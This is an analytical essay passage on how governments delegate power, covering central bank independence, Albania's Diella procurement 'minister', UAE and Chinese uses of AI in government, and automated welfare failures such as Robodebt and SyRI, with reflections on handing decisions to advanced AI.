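Politicians gave central banks power over interest rates voluntarily, and usually gave up only part of it. Within a week of winning the 1997 election, Britain's Labour government let the Bank of England set interest rates, partly to convince investors that it would keep inflation low. The government still chose the inflation target, and the law lets it take back control in an emergency. Some politicians may also have wanted a neutral bank in case they lost office. *More Effective Than We Thought* (Garriga and Rodriguez, 2019) reports 266 changes to central banks' legal independence between 1985 and 2012, of which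 77% strengthened it. The rest did not, so legislatures do go back on such decisions.

### Whether independence lowered inflation

Garriga and Rodriguez studied 118 developing countries between 1980 and 2013. They scored each central bank's legal independence from 0 to 1, using rules such as who can dismiss its governor and whether it may lend to the government. Their model predicts these yearly inflation rates for countries with flexible exchange rates:

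| Political system | Low independence (0.2) | High independence (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | 12.6% | 11.5% |
| Midway between autocracy and democracy | 13.4% | 9.7% |
| Democracy | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| Full democracy | 14.8% | 7.5% |

Central bank independence roughly halves inflation in a full democracy but lowers it by only about one percentage point in an autocracy. Democracies without it have slightly more inflation than autocracies, as the theory about elections suggests. Garriga and Rodriguez conclude that independence also works in non-democracies, but the effect is statistically significant only from the middle of their democracy scale upwards, so their results don't show that it works in an outright dictatorship.

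Bodea and Hicks (2014), in *Price Stability and Central Bank Independence*, offer an explanation for the difference, using data on 78 countries from 1973 to 2008. An independent central bank can reduce inflation by printing less money and by convincing people that it will. In a democracy, the opposition and the press can expose a government that pressures the bank or tries to change its statute. A dictator can do either with less risk. Bodea and Hicks found that the effect of independence on printing money depended on a country's political institutions.

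A larger study, Jung, Romelli and Farvaque's *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?*, supports them. It covers 155 countries from 1972 to 2023. Greater central bank independence slowed the growth of the money supply in democracies but had no significant effect in autocracies. The full benefits took about ten years to appear, and the money supply grew faster after governments reversed large reforms.

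The evidence that independent central banks lower inflation has weaknesses. Jung and colleagues found that the effect came mainly from reforms before 2001, so independence may help less where inflation is already low. Critics object, for example in the Mercatus Center's *The Myth of Central Bank Independence*, that studies measure legal independence rather than actual independence. A government can leave the law alone and appoint a friendly governor. Public hostility to inflation might also lead to both independent banks and low inflation, in which case the banks would wrongly get credit for an effect of public opinion.

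Both large studies try to rule out this last possibility by looking at reforms in neighbouring countries, because a neighbour's new law may encourage a country to copy it but shouldn't directly affect that country's prices. This helps, although neighbours often go through the same economic crises. There is reasonably good evidence that legal independence lowers inflation where courts, journalists and opposition parties can defend it, and little evidence that it does elsewhere.

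Non-democracies changed their central banks' legal independence at least 171 times between 1970 and 2012, mostly to increase it. Redwood (2022), in *Personalism and the politics of central bank independence under authoritarianism*, argues that part of the variation among these regimes depends on how far one person dominates, though the relationship is not linear. A ruler gives up little by signing a law that nobody can make him obey. For the same reason, a dictator's announcement that an independent AI now runs his courts would be poor evidence that he had given up control of them.

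### Political pressure on the Federal Reserve

Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, took away much of his central bank's independence by dismissing three governors in less than two years, the last in March 2021. He wanted lower interest rates, and the bank cut them. Turkish inflation passed 80% in 2022. The war in Ukraine raised energy prices everywhere, but inflation in the euro area peaked at around 11%.

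The United States is now testing how well its central bank, the Federal Reserve, can resist a president. Congress created the Fed in 1913. Its seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, so a seat normally opens every two years, and the president may remove a governor only "for cause". President Donald Trump wants lower interest rates, which a 12-member Fed committee sets. In August 2025 he tried to fire Governor Lisa Cook over allegations of mortgage fraud before she joined the Fed, which she denies. Khaleej Times' *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook* (2026) quotes her as saying that the allegations were a pretext and that he wanted to remove her because she "refused to bow to political pressure".

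On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that Cook could stay in office while her lawsuit continued. Associated Press' *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now* (2026) reports that on the same day the court let presidents fire the heads of other independent agencies at will, even where a statute requires a reason. The Fed is therefore an exception among independent agencies.

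A footnote in the ruling also said Trump could try again to remove Cook if he gave her proper notice and a chance to respond, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). He set up a committee of three administration officials, which plans to hold a closed hearing on 14 December, according to Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026). On 17 November, Cook's lawyer said she wouldn't attend and called the process a façade for a decision Trump had already made. The White House has threatened to go ahead without her.

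So far the pressure hasn't given Trump control of interest rates. Associated Press' *Unorthodox leadership change at the Fed* (2026) reports that the outgoing chair, Jerome Powell, stayed on as a governor instead of retiring as planned. He did so to protect the Fed's independence, and his decision also denied Trump a seat to fill. Kevin Warsh, Trump's choice as the new chair, hasn't simply followed Trump's wishes. In June, the Fed voted 12–0 against the rate cut Trump had demanded, according to Kuttner (2026), in *Kevin Warsh Decides Not to Be Trump's Toady*.

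The statute achieved this only because Cook sued, Powell delayed his retirement, and five judges agreed with her. An AI that set interest rates would have no career or reputation at stake and, under present law, no right to sue if a president replaced it, so somebody else would have to defend its independence.

### Project Cybersyn in Chile

In July 1971, a young Chilean engineer named Fernando Flores wrote to Stafford Beer, a British expert in cybernetics, the study of communication and control. Salvador Allende's elected socialist government was quickly taking over private firms and needed a way to manage them. Flores and Beer designed Project Cybersyn to do this. *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (Medina, 2011) is a detailed history of the project.

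Factories sent figures to a single mainframe computer in Santiago by telex, a system for sending typed messages over a wire. They reported things like raw material stocks and the share of workers who were absent. Software compared each figure with its normal range. If absences at a textile mill jumped, the system would alert the mill first. If the mill didn't solve the problem within an agreed time, the alert would go to the officials above it, and eventually to the national development agency.

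The software therefore selected which problems to report and to whom, while people decided what to do about them. Beer wanted factories to solve as many of their own problems as possible. The team also built an economic simulator and an operations room where officials were supposed to discuss the data, but officials never ran the economy from it. As Medina notes, the team never finished the system. By May 1973 it covered only about a quarter of the nationalised firms, some of them only partly, although a British newspaper had announced that January that a computer was running Chile.

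Chile's telex network was most useful in October 1972, when truck owners who opposed Allende went on strike and threatened supplies of food and fuel. The government used the network to find out where goods were running short, which roads were open and which trucks were still available. One official later said that about 200 loyal trucks had kept essential supplies moving while 40,000 stood idle. He was not a neutral witness, but the network clearly helped officials respond faster.

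Officials benefited from the telex machines, though, rather than the forecasting software. They used the machines to send each other messages and made their own decisions. The government still needed a political bargain to settle the strike, which ended in November after Allende brought military commanders into his cabinet.

On 11 September 1973, the armed forces overthrew Allende, and Cybersyn ended with his government. Nobody had given the software any power, so Cybersyn is weak evidence about whether a democracy would accept rule by a machine. It does support the idea that a crisis makes a government value faster information, which could be how an AI adviser gains influence. It also shows that a state loses little by abandoning a system if people can still do the work.

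### OGAS and the Soviet ministries

The Soviet Union's most ambitious plan for a national computer network failed, which suggests that autocracies do not always find it easy to hand decisions to machines. The country seemed well suited to doing so because it had no competitive elections, its economy ran on central planning, and in 1961 the Communist Party declared cybernetics one of the main tools for creating a communist society. Benjamin Peters explains why the plan failed in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016).

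Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, began work in 1962 on the network later known as OGAS, the Russian acronym for a national automated system for collecting and processing information. He wanted a main computing centre in Moscow, about 200 regional centres and as many as 20,000 local ones in factories and other workplaces. The network would let planners track factory output and adjust supplies much faster than they could on paper. Glushkov warned that without automation the planning bureaucracy would have to grow nearly fortyfold by 1980. He also hoped to replace cash with electronic payments, but his superiors told him to drop the idea.

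The planners would still have set the country's goals, so this wasn't a plan for rule by computer, but it would have changed which officials had power. A ministry that alone knew how much its factories could make could bargain for easier targets and more money. Factory managers hid spare materials for similar reasons. Accurate figures in a shared network would have taken away both advantages. The finance ministry and the Central Statistical Administration also competed for control of the computers.

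Opponents could reasonably object to the cost of OGAS. Glushkov himself told the government that it would be harder than the space and nuclear programmes combined. Meanwhile, economists were proposing to improve the economy by rewarding factories for making a profit, which needed no national network.

The Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, considered the plan on 1 October 1970. Its two most powerful members, Leonid Brezhnev and Alexei Kosygin, were away. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, suggested starting with simpler uses for computers, such as controlling the lights and music at a poultry farm to encourage hens to lay. The Politburo refused to fund the full network and approved a smaller programme. Ministries then built their own computer systems, many of which couldn't communicate with one another.

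Peters argues that Soviet officials behaved like unregulated competing businesses, while the Americans who built an early version of the internet had generous state funding and cooperated. Much of what historians know about the 1970 meeting comes from Glushkov's memories, so the ministries' side of the story may be missing. The ministries may also have been right about the cost. Soviet computers of 1970 could not have calculated a detailed plan for millions of products, even with honest data.

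OGAS is still a good reason to doubt that autocracies delegate easily. The Soviet constitution gave the finance ministry no veto, but in practice Garbuzov, the finance minister, could block the project. A dictator with Stalin's personal power might have forced it through, so the case is better evidence about autocracies with a collective leadership than about one-man rule. The ministries accepted computers that they controlled but resisted a network that would have exposed their work to others. AI might enter a modern autocracy in the same way, with each ministry buying a system that serves its own interests.

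### Where the comparison with central banks fails

Central banks come closest to showing that a democracy can benefit from giving up a power, but their job is narrow. Parliament can tell a bank to keep inflation near 2%, the statistics office can publish the actual figure, and voters can see within a few years whether the bank has failed. An AI that ran a whole government would have to balance health care against taxes and defence, and no single number could show whether it had balanced them well. The time-inconsistency argument also applies only when people agree on a goal and can predict why politicians will abandon it.

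Central banks are also run by people, who pay the prices that their decisions affect, who retire, and whom legislators can question in public. The Fed's 12 voting members have different backgrounds and can vote against each other, as several did in April 2026, whereas 12 copies of one AI model might always agree.

A legislature can rewrite a central bank's statute. Congress could change the Fed's mandate or abolish the Fed through an ordinary law, and the Fed could not stop it by force. This is in some tension with Rogoff's argument, because people won't believe a bank is independent if politicians can end its independence whenever they like. Staggered terms are a compromise. A president usually has to wait years to replace most of the governors, but the public can eventually get a different central bank if it keeps electing politicians who want one.

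That balance would be harder to strike with an AI. If a minister could change its instructions in an afternoon, unions would expect her to do so before the next election, and they would trust the AI's promises no more than hers. Making the instructions permanent would make the promises believable, but the public would be stuck with them. To copy what works about central banks, a legislature would have to make the instructions slow, but not impossible, to change.

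## Governments that have given AI official duties

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister promised to let an AI award public contracts so that politicians would no longer control them, much as other countries had done with interest rates. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) had already promised to give an AI a seat in its cabinet. China's courts use AI widely but forbid it to replace a judge. Albania is an electoral democracy with weak institutions, the UAE is a federation of monarchies, and China is a one-party state. In all three, people still have the legal power to overrule the software.

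| Country | What the government announced | Place on the ladder so far | Who can overrule the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | An AI that awards every public contract | Advice and routine paperwork | Officials, the prime minister, the courts |
| UAE | An AI that drafts laws and advises the cabinet | Mostly advice, including draft rules | Ministers and the rulers of the seven emirates |
| China | AI help for judges, who must still decide | Advice on individual cases | The judge, senior judges, the Communist Party |

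### How an Albanian chatbot became a "minister"

Diella started as an assistant on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for official documents. The assistant launched on 19 January 2025 and had 972,000 interactions by that September, according to government figures in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. About 36,000 documents carry its digital seal. Issuing a certificate is technically a decision about an individual case, but it requires little judgment if the facts are already in a database.

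This modest service may have reduced bribery. According to Radio Nacional's *NY Times për Diellën*, the New York Times reported that online applications had undercut an old system of bribing officials to speed up documents. An ordinary web form would have much the same effect, because the benefit comes from removing the clerk's chance to cause a delay.

On 11 September 2025, Albania's Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a member of his new cabinet. He promised that tenders, the competitions for government contracts, would be "100% incorruptible" (Shehu 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*). According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, Diella would manage and award all of them, though the government gave no details of how people would supervise it. Schmidt and Sorota, in *This Is No Way to Rule a Country*, value these contracts at more than $1 billion a year and call the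 plan the first real step by any country towards algocracy, or rule by algorithm. They argue against it partly because algorithms can't choose between competing values.

Rama had a strong reason to make the promise. He wants Albania to join the European Union by 2030, and corruption in public contracts is one of the main obstacles. He told the New York Times that Albania is "a country of cousins", where fully impartial dealings are hard. The people who run an AI still have relatives they could favor, even though the AI itself has none.

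Parliament hardly discussed the idea. On 18 September the government played a scripted, pre-recorded video in which the avatar said it had no personal ambitions. Fortune (2025) reports that opposition members banged on their desks and the speaker ended the session after 25 minutes. The cabinet's programme then passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber while the opposition boycotted. Members were voting on the whole programme, so the result is weak evidence that most of them wanted an AI to award contracts.

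Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice the avatar uses, says she agreed only to be the website's assistant for a year. She is suing for €1 million, and the government rejects her claim.

### What Diella has decided

Rama's promise would have put Diella on the second rung of the ladder, where an AI decides individual cases. In February 2026 an IT expert, Besmir Semanaj, told Shehu that there was no public evidence that the chatbot was making decisions on its own. Reida Kashta, who heads Albania's procurement agency, told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network in September 2026 that the project was still in development. Her colleagues had only just finished writing its technical specifications, according to El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, so Diella is very unlikely to have been awarding contracts before then.

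In March 2026 Rama said the reform should be complete in 2027, according to NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama* (2026). The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* reports that the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, has set a target of bringing AI into procurement by "autumn of next year". This government announcement is undated, but she most likely meant autumn 2027, which fits both Rama's deadline and the late arrival of the specifications.

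Rama still wants public procurement done entirely with AI. He told a forum in Paris in November 2026 that this was Albania's aim, according to 24 Orë's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje* (2026). But the system he presented in Albania about a week later, on 17 November according to Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026), would do much less. AI would analyse risks and prepare documents for a central purchasing body. Diella would also keep a file on each business, so that firms no longer had to collect the same papers for every bid, according to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*.

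At the same event Rama announced a second AI system, Gjoni, which will "soon" join Diella and handle a range of procurement processes. According to Albeu, he also said that, "contrary to what was said at the beginning", the process won't end with Diella, and anyone with concerns will be able to check it by hand. He expects losing bidders to want to read every page at first, and hopes they will gradually accept that they deserved to lose.

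He now asks Albanians to trust Diella because humans can look for mistakes, which is a better argument than his 2025 claim that they should trust it because no human would be involved. Even a small audit can be useful. If 2% of contracts were rigged and auditors picked 100 at random, they would have an 87% chance of picking at least one rigged contract. They would still have to recognise it, which depends on whether the rigging left any trace in the file.

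### The agency that built it

The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built and runs Diella. In December 2025, a special anti-corruption court put senior AKSHI officials under house arrest. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports the findings of the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists that later examined the case. Prosecutors accuse AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. Authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property and cash.

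Prosecutors have charged AKSHI's director, her deputy and two technology company owners, but hadn't indicted anyone by August 2026. Later that month police arrested Ergys Agasi, a businessman whom prosecutors consider a central figure in the group, as Tirana Times' *Was a Key National Security Institution Penetrated by Organized Crime?* (2026) reports. The suspect tenders don't include Diella's development, and El País found no sign that anyone had used the platform for wrongdoing.

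Prosecutors suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he dropped his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. The allegations suggest that tenders can go wrong through intimidation, which an AI that scored bids honestly would do little to prevent.

Suppose three firms could supply a ministry's computers, for €1 million, €1.1 million and €1.3 million. If a gang frightens off the two cheaper firms, an algorithm that nobody has tampered with will still give the contract to the third, because it is the only bidder left. The records show no sign of wrongdoing, but the public pays €300,000 more than it needed to. An official can get the same result without violence by writing requirements that only one firm's product meets.

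AI might do more good by looking for patterns across many contracts than by scoring each one. A firm whose rivals keep withdrawing at the last minute would stand out in a few years of records, even if each award looked correct. Rama now proposes a similar risk analysis. The analysis would be more convincing if prosecutors or outside auditors had their own copy of the records, since an agency under investigation for rigging tenders shouldn't be the only one looking for signs of it.

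The arrangement also fits the theory that politicians create neutral bodies when they expect to lose office. Rama's Socialists have won four general elections in a row, according to Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI*, so by that theory they have little need for a neutral body. The system they created depends on the prime minister, because the presidential decrees that appointed Rama and his cabinet made him responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Pressure from the EU gives him a different reason to accept outside checks, and it may explain the manual audit better than worry about the next election does.

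### A minister in name only

Thirty-nine members of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the decrees that mention Diella. They argued that the president had no power to create a new kind of ministry and that a machine doesn't meet the constitution's conditions for being a minister. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November.

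Albania's Constitutional Court rejected the request to repeal the decrees on Diella, the virtual minister, largely on technical grounds, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). The decrees gave a task to one named prime minister and set no general rules, so the court couldn't review them in the way the members who brought the case wanted. Those members also lacked standing to bring a dispute about the separation of powers. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, would have struck the passages down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

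The government won, but the majority found that Diella had never become a member of the cabinet. They described it as an AI platform that processes tender data, with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. They also said that a technological tool can't "create, extend, transfer or replace" a public power, and that the official who holds the power stays responsible for what the tool does, according to 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026). Institutions must also be able to suspend the system if someone might have tampered with its data.

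These principles would be hard to reconcile with the plan Rama announced in 2025. An official could still approve every recommendation without reading it, and a contract awarded that way would look lawful. But she would have to answer for decisions she hadn't made, which would give her a reason to read at least the recommendations for large contracts. A losing bidder would also have a person to take to court.

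### The UAE's plans for laws, the cabinet and public services

In February 2026, when Diella was still a chatbot, a government summit in Dubai gave it an award for innovation. Governments can evidently win prestige for an AI system long before it does the job they announced, which is a reason for caution about the UAE's own plans. The UAE has had a minister for AI since 2017, but the minister, Omar Al Olama, is a person, not an AI system.

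The UAE's most ambitious plan is to use AI in lawmaking. In April 2025 the cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which is to build an AI system that connects federal and local laws with court rulings, government procedures and public services. The system would track what each law does in practice and suggest changes. If a new licensing rule for delivery companies led to a surge of court cases, for instance, the AI could trace them to one badly written clause and propose new wording. The government expects the system to make lawmaking up to 70% faster, but that forecast doesn't address whether the laws would be any better.

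In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates and ruler of Dubai, announced that a "National AI System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet, without a vote, from January 2026. It would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state-owned companies. The cabinet meets in private, so outsiders can't tell whether the system has changed any of its decisions.

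AI has a larger role in public services. Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate, set aside 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) for 2025 to 2027 to automate its government and add AI throughout. Residents use one app, TAMM, for hundreds of services, and in October 2025 the emirate introduced a feature that can renew licences and pay bills automatically. This is the clearest case in the UAE of software acting rather than advising. Like Diella's certificates, these tasks mostly have an obvious right answer.

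A draft law is only advice until someone adopts it. Under the UAE's constitution, the cabinet prepares federal laws and the rulers of the seven emirates approve them. On important matters, five of the seven must agree, including the rulers of Abu Dhabi and Dubai. The Federal National Council can discuss a bill but can't block it, and a limited group of voters elects half of its 40 members. Because so few people can block a law, the rulers could adopt an AI's proposals quickly and abandon the system just as quickly, and citizens couldn't vote to do either.

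Drafting still gives the drafter influence. A minister who gets 50 suggested amendments a month will examine some closely and approve others with little scrutiny, and whoever chooses the 50 also decides which changes she won't consider. The UAE has no strong opposition to point out what the list omits.

The rulers may want AI for the information it could give them. A system that links laws to court cases could reveal a failing policy that the responsible minister would rather hide, but fear would still keep people from complaining.

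Abu Dhabi's rulers also seem to have limited the danger that engineers will gain too much power. Core42 and Microsoft supply the cloud computing for the emirate's plan. Core42 belongs to the technology group G42, whose chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser. A member of the ruling family is therefore in charge of a main supplier, although the family still depends on Microsoft, a foreign company, for part of the system.

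### China's rule for its courts

China's Supreme People's Court published opinions on AI in the courts in December 2022. The court encouraged judges to use AI for research, checking evidence and drafting, but said that AI must not replace the judge, however far the technology advances. Judges may use its output only as a reference. They make the decisions and bear the responsibility, and anyone using the system may refuse its help or stop using it at any time.

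The opinions are court policy, not a statute, so the court could revise them without asking the legislature. They have no expiry date and set targets that run to 2030. In 2024, judges in Shenzhen began using a system that helps with 85 steps of a case, from filing to drafting the judgment, and the Supreme People's Court released its own legal language model, Faxin. Both systems assist judges and leave the ruling to them.

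Judges may have less freedom to ignore the software in practice. In July 2022, five months before the opinions, the South China Morning Post reported that judges had to consult AI on every case and explain in writing if they rejected its recommendation. Suppose a judge hears 300 cases a year, disagrees with the software in one out of ten and needs two hours for each explanation. She would spend 60 hours a year on explanations, which she could avoid by always agreeing. The opinions give her a right to refuse the software's help, but that right means little if her superiors treat each refusal as a warning sign.

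*Automating Fairness?* (2021), by Rachel Stern and colleagues, describes how Chinese courts came to use software to help superiors monitor judges and to make decisions more uniform. If most burglars in a province get two years and one judge keeps giving them six months, software can find her quickly, whether she is taking bribes or hearing unusual cases. Stern and colleagues warn that the data are incomplete and the algorithms often untested, so the state could develop new blind spots while believing it sees more.

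The rule therefore protects a chain of command more than judicial independence. In 2017 Zhou Qiang, then president of the Supreme People's Court, publicly rejected judicial independence as a mistaken Western idea. Senior judges can overrule a colleague in difficult cases, and party committees oversee the courts. Since 2015, judges have been held responsible for their rulings for life. The party can promote, discipline or jail a judge, but none of this would work on a program. If an AI made the rulings, power would shift towards whoever maintained it.

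This is some evidence that a ruling party wants AI to strengthen its control of subordinates without putting a machine in charge of them or itself. Soviet ministries likewise accepted computers that they controlled themselves. But the rule may have more ordinary explanations. The judges on the court that wrote it have their own jobs to protect. Under the EU's AI Act, too, AI may support judges but shouldn't replace them, so the Chinese rule may reflect what lawyers everywhere think and have little to do with one-party government. The rule also covers only courts, and a party that insists on human judges might still give AI much more freedom in censorship or policing.

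### What three narrow cases can show about superintelligence

None of these governments has had to decide whether to hand power to a superintelligence. Their systems sort records, draft texts and answer questions, and officials could take the work back within months. One country of each type is also too few to compare democracies with autocracies. Albania has fewer than three million people and is trying to satisfy the EU, while China has 1.4 billion and answers to no outside body. Albania's promise went furthest, but a different prime minister might never have made it.

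The cases are more useful for asking why people kept the final decision. They may have kept it because today's AI isn't good enough. If so, governments will probably loosen their limits as AI improves, and a superintelligence would remove the main obstacle. Or officials may want to keep control or need somebody to hold responsible. A more capable AI wouldn't remove that obstacle and might make it bigger, because it would be harder to supervise.

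Albania's experience supports both explanations. The delay was a matter of competence, because engineers hadn't designed the system, but Rama added the manual audit because losing bidders wouldn't trust a machine's decision on its own. The Constitutional Court's reasoning concerned legal power and didn't depend on how well Diella worked. China's court was more explicit, ruling out AI judges however good they became. But a promise about future technology is easy to make, and the court could withdraw it if AI judges proved faster, fairer and just as obedient to the party. The UAE's plans fit either explanation, because a ruler who doubted the AI might give it only an advisory seat, and so might one who trusted it but meant to stay in charge.

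The three cases also lacked the pressure that could make a government skip human review. A ministry can wait a week for someone to review a contract or a draft law, and a defendant can wait for a judge. The cases therefore provide little evidence of what a government would do in a war, or if its neighbours seemed to be gaining from AI rule.

These cases provide even less evidence about whether people could check a much more capable system. A losing bidder can read a tender file, compare the prices and find an error, but a superintelligence's plan for a whole economy would be at least as hard to judge as the imaginary budget with 40,000 connected rules.

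Albania may soon offer better evidence than any of the announcements. If Gjoni starts work in 2027, researchers could count how many losing bidders ask to see their files, how many find mistakes and how often an official reverses the result. A fall in requests would be hard to interpret by itself, because bidders might have learned to trust the system or given up on it. Auditors could tell the difference by continuing to check contracts that nobody had complained about.

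## How courts, laws and voters have stopped automated government

Albania's Constitutional Court set limits on Diella while the government was still deciding what the system would do. Courts in Australia and the Netherlands helped end automated systems that had been running for years. These cases are the best evidence that democratic institutions resist handing decisions to machines, although in the two clearest cases governments ignored warnings for about five years.

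### How Robodebt produced false debts

Australia pays unemployment and similar benefits by the fortnight, and people who earn more in a fortnight receive less. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government used an automated scheme, later nicknamed Robodebt, to find people who had under-reported their wages. The software took a person's income from tax records, calculated a fortnightly average and compared it with what they had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, they had to prove that their report was right. If they couldn't, the government demanded money back.

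In an invented example of what went wrong, a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or $26,000 in total, and then loses her job. She correctly reports no income for the other 13 fortnights and receives $500 in each. Averaging spreads her earnings over all 26 fortnights, at $1,000 each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar above $100, the software calculates that she should have received only $50 a fortnight and bills her for 13 × $450, or $5,850, although she owes nothing. The method is reliable only for people with steady pay, which people who move in and out of work don't have.

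Under Robodebt, the Australian government raised at least $1.763 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest compensation. The government recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by cutting later benefits and keeping tax refunds. The judgment refers to many documented deaths connected to the debts. The government had expected the budget package that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years. Instead, the scheme has cost it more than $2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

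### Five years of warnings

Lawyers in the Department of Social Services warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required officials to use what people actually earned each fortnight. In February 2015 a briefing told the minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need new legislation. Weeks later, the version of the plan for Cabinet said that no new legislation was needed and didn't mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official, Mark Withnell, had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the department's staff during the drafting.

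From 2016, the tribunal that reviewed benefit decisions repeatedly ruled against averaging, but each ruling could cancel only one person's debt. The government could have appealed or changed its policy. Shorten says in *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP* that ministers "just pretended the decisions weren't happening". He belonged to the rival party, but Beach also found that the government had continued the scheme despite numerous tribunal decisions against it.

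Australia's Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, investigated Robodebt in 2017 and concluded that it complied with the law. The Anti-Corruption Commission found that a second official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled that investigation. The Commission didn't refer either official for prosecution, because a criminal court couldn't use their key admissions. Outside lawyers concluded in August 2018 that averaging was not permitted, but The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that their advice stayed in draft and nobody acted on it.

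The scheme ended soon after a debtor challenged it in court. Deanna Amato discovered her debt in January 2019, when the government took her whole tax refund of $1,709.87. It had sent eight letters to an old address. Victoria Legal Aid's *‘I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice’* (2019) describes how its lawyers brought her case that June. In September the Solicitor-General advised the government that aspects of averaging were unlawful, and in November the government stopped raising debts based on averages alone. It then agreed to court orders stating that Amato's debt was wrong, so the question never went to a contested trial.

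Catherine Holmes led the Robodebt Royal Commission, which reported in 2023. She called the "ineffectiveness" of the Ombudsman, the tribunal and other checks disheartening, as quoted in *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, APRA. The Ombudsman had relied on information from the officials he was investigating. If an AI ran the department, its watchdogs might rely on the AI for information in the same way.

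### SyRI and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch officials used software called System Risk Indication (SyRI) to look for benefit and tax fraud. A city could ask for a project that combined records on residents' work, benefits, taxes, debts and housing, and the software flagged those who matched a secret risk profile. Officials then decided whom to investigate. In 2014 the Council of State, which advises on draft laws, objected that the list of permitted data left out almost nothing, but the government went ahead.

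Civil rights groups sued in 2018. On 5 February 2020, a district court in The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had kept the risk profile secret to stop fraudsters adapting to it, so neither the judges nor the people it flagged could check it. The judges also saw a risk of discrimination, because officials had used SyRI only in poor neighbourhoods. But they accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud. The government didn't appeal, and in 2024 parliament finished passing a broader law on sharing data between agencies, which critics nicknamed "Super SyRI".

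The Dutch childcare benefits scandal did much more damage. The tax authority pays parents an advance towards childcare, and for years it demanded the whole sum back from families who had made small mistakes, such as leaving out a signature. Some owed tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to choose applications for checking, and one of the model's risk factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that officials reviewed the high-risk applications by hand, but nobody told them why the model had rated an application high-risk.

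The National Ombudsman criticised the tax authority's treatment of parents in August 2017, but the highest administrative court kept upholding the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the parents' treatment an unprecedented injustice and blamed the judges as well as ministers and legislators. Mark Rutte's government resigned the following month.

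| System | Early official warning | Reversal | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Late 2014, from the department's lawyers | November 2019, when the government gave up averaging | About 5 years |
| SyRI | 2014, from the Council of State | February 2020, in court | More than 5 years |
| Dutch childcare benefits | August 2017, from the Ombudsman | October 2019, when the top court dropped the rule | About 2 years |

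The childcare case looks faster only because the Ombudsman's warning came years after the harm began. It is also weaker evidence about automation because, although software helped choose whom to check, people wrote the rule that ruined families and judges enforced it.

A five-year delay would do more damage if an AI controlled more than benefits. In the imaginary country, the AI adds 3% to income but has a 1% chance each year of going wrong and halving it. If voters took five years instead of one to stop a failing AI, the expected loss would rise from about 0.5% of income a year to about 2.5%, which would cancel most of the 3% gain.

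### What voters did

Voters stopped none of these systems directly. Australia's governing coalition won the elections of 2016 and 2019 while Robodebt was running. People with false debts made up less than 3% of the electorate, and an election covers many other issues. Rutte's government resigned only two months before an election that was due anyway. His party came first again, and he stayed on as prime minister.

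Elections helped less directly. Labor won power in Australia in May 2022 and set up the Royal Commission, which published thousands of documents. Lawyers used them to argue that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had recklessly ignored the possibility. The government had already settled the original class action for about $112 million. In 2025 it agreed to pay up to $548.5 million more, and the Federal Court approved the new settlement in June 2026.

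A few voters have been able to vote for an AI by name. In 2024 Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and promised to let VIC, a chatbot he had built with ChatGPT, make the decisions. He won about 3% of the vote. In Britain that year, a businessman who campaigned as "AI Steve" received 179 votes in Brighton and came last. These results are weak evidence of how voters view AI rule, because novelty candidates usually lose and neither chatbot could have run a city.

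### Offices that only people can hold

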